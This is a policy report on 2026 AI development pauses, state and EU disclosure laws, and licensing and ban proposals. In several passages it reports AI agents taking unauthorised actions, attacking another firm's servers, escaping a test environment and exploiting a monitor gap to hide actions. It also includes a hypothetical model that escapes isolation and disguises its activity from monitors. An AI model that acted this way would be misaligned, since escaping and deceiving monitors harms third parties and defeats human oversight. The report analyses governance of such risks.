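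Outside scrutiny was limited. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier that year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. OpenAI alone judged that its protections were good enough to restart, and it admitted that future models might find other gaps.

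### Anthropic's summer halt

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

On 31 August, less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also stopped some work, pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halting cybersecurity tests by outside companies. Claude models had taken unauthorised actions during tests in which Anthropic had deliberately turned off their usual safeguards against hacking. In at least one case, the outside test environment was also misconfigured.

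Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that pre-training researchers took on safeguard and security work. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job. According to Fortune (2026), the engineers began moving in April, before the halts, so the company had been short of security staff for some time.

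Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that ends a task when a model appears to be escaping. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune welcomed the changes at both companies, but some thought they did not go far enough.

### The delay announced in November

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would postpone pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" but says companies need to slow down at this stage. He promises that Anthropic will stop if it comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely.

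Anthropic delayed its next model because it had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training, not because of an incident, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The higher standards particularly concerned protecting model weights against theft and making models behave reliably. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It was also building restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

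Smaller research projects continued. Amodei acknowledged that these would recover only some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had just released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so the delay affected the next generation.

Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models that fell short of its standards, and at the same time limited internal use of another while tests continued. Anthropic would extend the training delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. A more precise condition would be easier for outsiders to check, but harder to write before the company knew what problems it would find. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are independent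 assessors with nearly the same access as employees. They could in principle see whether Anthropic kept its word, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could see in August whether OpenAI kept its word.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's new waiting rule targets recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work, and can examine it before it influences its successor.

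A fixed wait lengthens the development cycle proportionally more as development gets faster. If each generation of models takes six months to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8 per cent. If AI cut the build time to two weeks, the same wait would double the cycle. However fast the work became, the wait would limit the number of generations that could each help to build the next to about 26 a year.

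Anthropic's two-week wait is much longer than the three days Apollo Research had to test Astra, but it may be too short to reveal behaviour that appears only in long or unusual tasks. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days at first, which is more than four times as long. During its own wait, Anthropic can keep using its previous model for the same research. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei calls these voluntary steps experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to drop them.

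### Promises that depend on rivals

Both companies had promised to slow down under certain conditions before they had any need to. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level even during development. When OpenAI said on 7 August that Astra might reach that level, it slowed the model's development as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing a model because of the model's hacking skills. OpenAI voluntarily notified the US government.

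The April 2025 version of the framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, admit publicly that it is making the change, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, though they could still be weak if the rival's are very weak.

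Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has a significant lead over its rivals, and only until it loses its lead or has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

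This is the kind of pause Bostrom finds most attractive. But it gives no protection when two companies are level, which is when the race models predict the greatest temptation to cut back on safety. A company in second place doesn't have to stop, even if its model is just as dangerous as the leader's. Companies also can't measure their lead reliably while rivals keep their best models for internal use.

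The broadest promises don't mention rivals, but they are also the least precise. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard if going ahead would create an "unacceptable safety risk", which it doesn't define. Hours after Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a series of capability levels. A company would have to prove that it can handle the risks of each level before moving up to it. They began with monitoring, meaning that people should be able to see and understand what a model is doing.

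OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate the score differently, which makes it difficult to compare companies. UA.News points out that the proposal does not specify what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

Even a weak promise can serve as a trial of a rule that governments might later make compulsory. The 14-day wait, for example, could show whether researchers learn anything important about a model in its first two weeks, but only if Anthropic publishes what they find.

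### Costs and benefits

OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not said how much they cost. Its monitoring alone uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference being monitored. Six weeks is a significant delay for Anthropic because leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Neither company seems to have suffered much commercially. OpenAI began releasing Astra 16 days after it announced its August halt. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and Parekh reports that they rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news of Amodei's essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down.

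The safety benefits are harder to judge. A model that isn't running can't attack anyone, so a halt reduces the danger while it lasts. Whether the danger is lower afterwards depends on the work done in the meantime.

OpenAI did get faster at noticing trouble, taking about a week to discover its agents' part in the July attack but 15 minutes to flag the September escape. This comparison somewhat overstates the August halt's effect, because one model's query to a chatbot is a much simpler event than a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents. Engineers might also have been able to build the new monitors without stopping any training. The September incident happened less than four weeks after the largest run restarted, and it exposed a gap that the August work had missed. The September halt produced more concrete results, since the simulated escapes revealed real flaws that OpenAI then repaired,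 but nobody knows how many remain.

### Whether others would stop too

No company in these cases stopped because another had. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to match OpenAI's pause, and its summer halt was a response to its own incidents. When Anthropic announced the November delay, OpenAI responded with proposals, and UA.News mentions no matching delay. By then, companies had signed a joint letter in favour of "pacing" development, but Axios observed that "neither is stopping".

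The Australian Institute of International Affairs' article argues that states will not hold back either, because they increasingly see AI as necessary for their survival and influence. It cites the American restrictions on advanced chips. Within a year of Washington tightening them, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing chips for a Huawei phone that the controls were meant to block. This is a good reason to expect a country left out of a pause to try to catch up, but it is weaker evidence about a pause that China had agreed to and could verify.

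The halts of 2026 can't settle the argument because none lasted long enough for a rival to threaten a company's position. They ranged from 11 days to about six weeks, while Amodei estimates the American lead over China at six to twelve months. No company has yet had to choose between continuing a halt and keeping its lead.

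## The record of disclosure laws and official review

Outsiders learned about most of the halts of 2026 only when the companies chose to announce them. Three American states and the European Union now have laws that require developers of frontier models to disclose some of that information, while the US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary review and a signed promise.

### Three state laws and a European one

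California acted first. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, turns those recommendations into law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls it a "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the date the law took effect.

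According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the safety framework that SB 53 requires must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects unreleased weights, when it consults outsiders, and how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will get around its controls. A company may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must keep the full version for five years. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though reasonable mistakes made in good faith are exempt.

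The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions and will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The large developers pay for this office, which can add reporting duties by regulation.

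Large developers may not build or operate a frontier model in New York until they have filed a disclosure statement with this office. Although the requirement resembles licensing, the statement only has to give names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the act sets no safety test that a developer must pass before filing. A company that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). In the version the state senate passed in May, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of the California model and adds a yearly independent audit. The Illinois Senate Democrats' summary of the signed law, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*,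 describes the same audit and reporting duties.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Their developers must generally keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. Article 55 also requires the developer to test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign.

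| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | General-purpose models; stricter duties above 10^25 |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
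| Outside scrutiny | Company must say how it uses outsiders | Same as California | Yearly audit | Outside tests under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a model | None | None, once the developer has filed | None, once the developer has filed | The Commission can restrict or recall it |

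In all three states, the main duties and the penalties in the table apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the attorney general can sue for those penalties. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, while New York's maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million, about half an hour of that company's revenue. The original RAISE Act allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and the final version cut them by 90 per cent.

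### One incident under each law

Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a large developer discovers that an unreleased model left its isolated environment during an internal hacking test, broke into another firm's server and copied some files. The model also disguised its activity so that the developer's monitors would miss it. Nobody was hurt, and the other firm spent $2 million on repairs.

New York and Illinois copy SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident", which requires either actual harm or a model that deceives its developer. Nobody was hurt in the break-in, and $2 million in repairs is far too little to count as catastrophic harm. The model did hide its activity, but the developer would have to report the break-in only if that deception showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception should not apply, because this test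 was about hacking.

If the developer accepts that reading, its duties are as follows.

| Law | Incident report due | What else officials receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 16 March | A summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Anonymised totals in January 2029 |
| RAISE Act | 4 March | The same summary, on a schedule the office accepts | Anonymised totals in January 2029 |
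| SB 315 | 4 March | The same summary, and a redacted audit report | Anonymised totals by January 2029, and the redacted audit report |
| EU AI Act | 6 March, if the developer has signed the code | Further reports and any documents the Commission requests | No required notice of the incident |

Without the disguise, no state would require an incident report, even if the model had broken into the same server and copied the same files. The developer is also the first to judge whether the deception increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois leave a little less room for delay than California, because their 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days start when the incident is discovered.

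The European code asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, whether or not the model deceived anyone. That duty may not cover this model, because Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that never planned to sell the model in Europe could argue that it did not have to report the breach to the Commission.

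The state laws require the developer to publish a report on the model only if it releases the model.

The Illinois auditor might learn more. The auditor gets unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and cannot be paid according to the findings. But the developer can restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. The audit covers the part of the act on safety frameworks and transparency, not the part that requires developers to report incidents. An auditor would therefore check whether the developer followed its own incident procedure, but would not have to decide whether it should have reported this incident.

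An employee could also report the break-in. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer with other duties who saw the break-in would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Enforcement so far

No fines are publicly known under California's law, which has been in force for eleven months, or under the European rules, which the Commission could not enforce with fines until August 2026. New York and Illinois have had nothing to enforce, because the reporting duties in their laws have not begun.

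The number of incident reports in California is also unknown. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised totals until 1 January 2027. The absence of fines could mean companies are complying or that officials have missed violations.

The first prominent accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came in February 2026. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with advanced hacking skills. OpenAI denied breaking the law and replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable, but if a promise in the framework is ambiguous, the attorney general has to prove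 what the promise meant.

By September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The site also reported that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July. If the attack counted as a critical safety incident, the company had until 4 August to report it to California. If New York's rule had been in force, OpenAI would have had until 23 July.

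On 30 September, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies. The FTC does not enforce any of the four laws, so its investigation provides little evidence about whether they work.

European officials negotiated some access to Anthropic's Mythos model before they had the power to impose fines. The Commission confirmed the agreement on 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). By then, Anthropic's first partners had been using the model for almost eight weeks.

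### The June order on government review

The federal government wanted to see such models earlier. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' ability to hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

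The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. Developers can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

Under the order, the review takes place up to 30 days before a model's release to partners, although PPC Land describes it as up to 30 days before public release. Officials would have had to review Mythos Preview before 7 April, when about 50 organisations got access, so they would have seen it at least two months before the public got Fable 5.

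The order's deadlines bind the agencies, but developers do not have to take part, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release, but it does not remove the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's action forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

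Trump planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but pulled back because he thought it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, says that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

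Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order is voluntary in form but builds significant institutions. Once the NSA has tests, staff and working relationships with developers, Congress could make the review compulsory without creating a new regulator. But the new tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify for review on that ground. The public also would not see the results of a classified test.

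The order also addresses the shortage of people to repair software. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to check reported flaws, decide which are most urgent and coordinate patches. Companies' participation is also voluntary. The clearinghouse might help maintainers of open-source projects more than another list of flaws would, provided it also brings them help writing patches.

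### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the promises are voluntary and nobody can enforce them in court.

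The accord could bring in outside auditors before the Illinois requirement begins in 2028. Its value depends on what the auditors are allowed to examine and whether they publish their findings. Illinois law sets conditions that an audit must meet, and a company that fails to arrange one faces a penalty.

Companies have an uneven record with earlier promises of this type. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept promises they made in 2023. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The scores partly measure openness, because some of these companies may have had good security that they did not describe in public, but the lack of disclosure is still a problem for anyone deciding whether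 to trust a promise.

### The case for disclosure in steps

Supporters of disclosure laws argue that governments need information before they can respond sensibly. The Center for AI Safety says officials need to know what frontier systems can do and how developers assess and reduce catastrophic risks. SB 53 acknowledges that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. It mainly adds common minimum standards, penalties for false statements, and confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, which outsiders otherwise rarely hear about.

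These laws are also hard for officials to abuse. An official who only receives reports can't block a company's model to help its rival or demand a favour in return for approval. The $500 million revenue threshold spares small firms most of the work. Large companies can use one framework in all three states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California and New York require identical frameworks and that Illinois copies the same list of subjects.

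Legislators can add duties as they learn more. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 describes a requirement for yearly audits starting in 2030, a date meant to give auditing firms time to develop. California's final law left out the audits, as did New York's. In *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), MultiState expected supporters to try again to require them. Within months, Illinois adopted audits starting in 2028, two years earlier than California's draft had proposed. California must also review its definitions of frontier models and developers every year starting in 2027.

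The same flexibility lets legislators weaken a law, as New York did when it cut its penalties before the act took effect. Congress could also displace state laws entirely. The three acts already allow for some federal rules. A company may meet California's or New York's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois also expects such a standard to match its requirements for risk assessments and audits.

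Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, defended it as a middle course. He told reporters, according to the Daily Herald, that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel with safeguards instead of bans or a hands-off approach. His examples support stricter rules than his bill contains. A regulator has to certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it, even if the manufacturer has published a safety plan and hired an auditor.

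### The case against relying on it

In the example above, the developer could report the break-in to New York and Illinois on 4 March and run the same test again on 5 March. None of the state laws would stop it unless its own framework forbade the test, and even then the attorney general could only seek a penalty afterwards. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, but that power is most useful once the model is on the market. The office of the California state senator who wrote SB 53 says the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, so the firm whose server the model attacked would have to sue under existing law.

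The state laws also rely heavily on what developers report about themselves. Developers set their thresholds, assess their models, decide whether an incident is serious enough to report and choose what to redact. Whistleblowers and auditors can correct some of this. Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI told Mission Local that mandatory audits under SB 1047, along with a duty to take additional measures, could have started to address incidents like the one at OpenAI.

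What an audit can find depends on what it examines. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring because they studied the technical system. Illinois requires auditors to have access to technical expertise and to assess internal controls, but doesn't specifically require them to test whether a model could escape. An annual audit could confirm that a company followed its written procedures and still miss a weakness that its next model would exploit.

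Reporting deadlines of days are slow compared with the incidents. OpenAI's model reached an outside chatbot in September and kept running for about two and three-quarter hours in all. A 72-hour deadline can't limit the damage from an event that short, though a prompt report could help other companies prevent similar ones. California lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the list does not include other developers. A rival with the same flaw in its test environment might have to wait up to a year for the state's annual report, which will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

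## Licensing and ban proposals: what their texts would do

Under a disclosure law, the developer still decides whether to train or release a model. Since 2023 politicians, campaigners and AI companies have proposed giving part of that decision to a public authority, and several of them published competing plans in the autumn of 2026.

### From the first licensing proposals to SB 1047

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate committee for an agency to grant and withdraw licences for the most capable AI systems. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect projects above a threshold of capability or computing power and could restrict how developers used the results. Smaller models would need no licence or audit. OpenAI also suggested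 that the leading developers agree to limit how fast capability grows each year, an early form of what Amodei now calls pacing.

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote a model bill for Congress. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, lists provisions of the bill that include monitoring of AI hardware, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers for officials who face an imminent threat.

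California's SB 1047 got further. It covered models that cost over $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations to train. Before training one, developers were required to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It was not strictly a licensing law, because developers judged that risk themselves and no agency had to approve the model. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it would regulate large models even when people used them for harmless tasks, while smaller models might be just as dangerous.

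Newsom's objection is part of a wider dispute about whether to regulate models or their uses. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, supporters of rules on uses want developers to experiment without burdensome licences, while supporters of rules on models want developers to bear the cost of compliance so that everybody else can adopt AI freely. Rules on uses work poorly against catastrophic risks, because criminals won't obey them and a model can escape during testing, before anyone has put it to use.

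### Aircraft, medicines and reactors

Under approval regulation, a product stays off the market until the regulator approves it. Many AI proposals that people call licensing only give the government power to block a model, so the model goes on sale unless officials act.

Three industries supply most of the examples.

| | Aircraft | Medicines | Nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator approves | A design, then each aircraft | A drug for stated uses | A site, a design and an operator |
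| When the maker needs approval | Before carrying passengers | Before human trials, and again before sale | Before construction and before operation |
| Main evidence | Calculations and test flights | Trials on growing numbers of patients | An analysis of possible accidents |
| Where the comparison with AI fails | Nobody can calculate a model's behaviour from its design | A drug works the same way inside and outside a trial | Nobody can copy a reactor onto a portable drive |

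Drug approval is a useful comparison for AI licensing in one respect, because regulators approve some drugs without fully understanding how they work, relying on trials much as AI evaluators rely on tests. But drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval process, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to the news site Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A regulator would have to decide how much a model must change before it needs a new licence.

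Aviation regulators make the same decision about modified aircraft, and they got it badly wrong with the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 737 Max as a failure of self-regulation, because pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the plane's limitations. But the plane also had a federal certificate, as a new version of a design from the 1960s. A licence is only as reliable as the checking behind it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing's own employees do much of that checking.

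Nuclear regulation is the closest match for the danger from internal deployment, because an operator needs permission before building something dangerous. Amodei thinks that today's models resemble aircraft, but that the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear weapons material and need stricter rules.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they had not yet published its text. They unveiled the bill on 23 September.

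Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, according to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also pause all other "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then need federal approval, in effect a licence, to deploy advanced systems, according to an AP report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, which calls the agency the Department of Artificial Intelligence.

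The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage. It would supervise the removal of any dangerous capability it found, such as the ability to launch unauthorised cyberattacks or get around a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke or evaded the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. The United States would also have to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

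The pause would end once the department and its rules existed, whether or not anyone had learned to make AI safer. The department might be created quickly. The Department of Homeland Security opened two months after President George W. Bush signed the law establishing it, but it took over existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to write new rules, and major federal rules often take a year or more. A president could end the pause early by accepting weak rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

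The summary does not define "advanced AI", give a compute threshold or specify whether a company's own use of a model counts as deployment. If it doesn't count, and companies need approval only to serve customers, they can still use an unapproved model to build the next one once the pause is over.

### Would the ban cover models that already exist?

Published accounts of the bill define superintelligence in different ways.

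| Account | A system is banned if it | Would it cover the best models of late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, first test | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in a broad range of tasks, or could easily be changed to do so | Possibly |
| Sponsors' summary, second test | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Probably not |
| AP | Exceeds human cognitive ability, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Probably not |
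| MeriTalk | Surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or has dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands | Possibly |

A system that meets either test in the sponsors' summary counts as superintelligence. The first test is easy to meet because a model only has to match people, and only in "a broad range" of tasks. The summary does not state whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best expert in each field. A model that writes software, answers expert-level science questions and finds unknown flaws in operating systems would probably qualify if compared with an average adult, but it would still fall short of the best experts at many tasks. A prosecutor could quote Amodei, who wrote in November that AI is "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain".

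The test also covers models that could "easily be modified" to have the banned capability. A public model that refuses many requests could therefore still fall under the ban, because the company's engineers could remove those refusals.

The second test looks for a much more extreme ability. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, but defeating a government would be far harder. The test is difficult to apply because nobody can reliably measure whether a model could disempower humanity, and a model with that ability might not show it.

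As MeriTalk words it, a model would be illegal if it had a dangerous capability, such as being able to get around a shutdown command. In the sponsors' summary, the department's job is to remove such a capability, so the developer could repair the model and continue.

If the broad reading of the first test is right, the bill would outlaw products that millions of people use. Its sponsors seem to want a narrower ban, since Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". The drafters could exempt models already on sale, or adopt the Future of Life Institute's standard of outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. But a developer might build a system it could not control before reaching that standard. A lower limit would give more warning, but it would also ban a larger number of useful systems.

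### Amodei's aviation plan

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei argues that nobody knew enough about the risks in 2023 and 2024 to write good rules, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He now supports binding rules because he believes Mythos Preview has shown that some of the dangers are real.

Under Amodei's plan, a qualified outsider would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Either a government agency or private organisations under official supervision could do the testing. The government could block a model's deployment if the tests pointed to unacceptable risks. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism.

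Under the FAA's system, an airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the regulator approves it. Amodei's plan is looser in this respect, because it would let the government block a model after a bad assessment rather than require approval first. The plan's main remedy applies to deployment, so a company could presumably keep training a model that had failed.

His September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would let in embedded evaluators. Second, industry and democratic governments would together govern the pace of development. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The second step needs government help because, as the Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* points out, American antitrust law may forbid large competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

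### The October draft

In October Politico revealed that Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill as the legal form of the framework Anthropic had published in June. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review the developers, who could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the findings.

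The power to stop a model is much narrower in the draft bill than in the June essay. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It must also come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. The draft bill omits automated research, the fourth danger in the June essay. An evaluator who finds such a risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the department must then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency may halt a model's development, release or internal use.

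Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The department could still have argued that the next attack might be worse, but it would have had to convince a judge that the danger was imminent. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not stop a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people.

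The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows why a company might want a judge involved. Anthropic has said export controls forced it to suspend the models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The administration had already banned the company from Pentagon contracts in February. A court hearing would make it harder for officials to punish a developer they disliked, but it would also take time, and even a day's delay could allow a model to do a lot of damage.

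The draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Illinois could lose its audits before the first one took place, and New York's new office could lose much of its work. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. The draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" at the time, but said it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

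Pre-emption can also be temporary. A House draft from June would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, large developers would have faced independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audits and the main limits on states would have expired together, so states would have regained their powers unless Congress renewed the law.

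### Five principles and a speed limit

Amodei's essay of 30 November goes well beyond the October draft. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his five principles. Companies would assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to help build a better one, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

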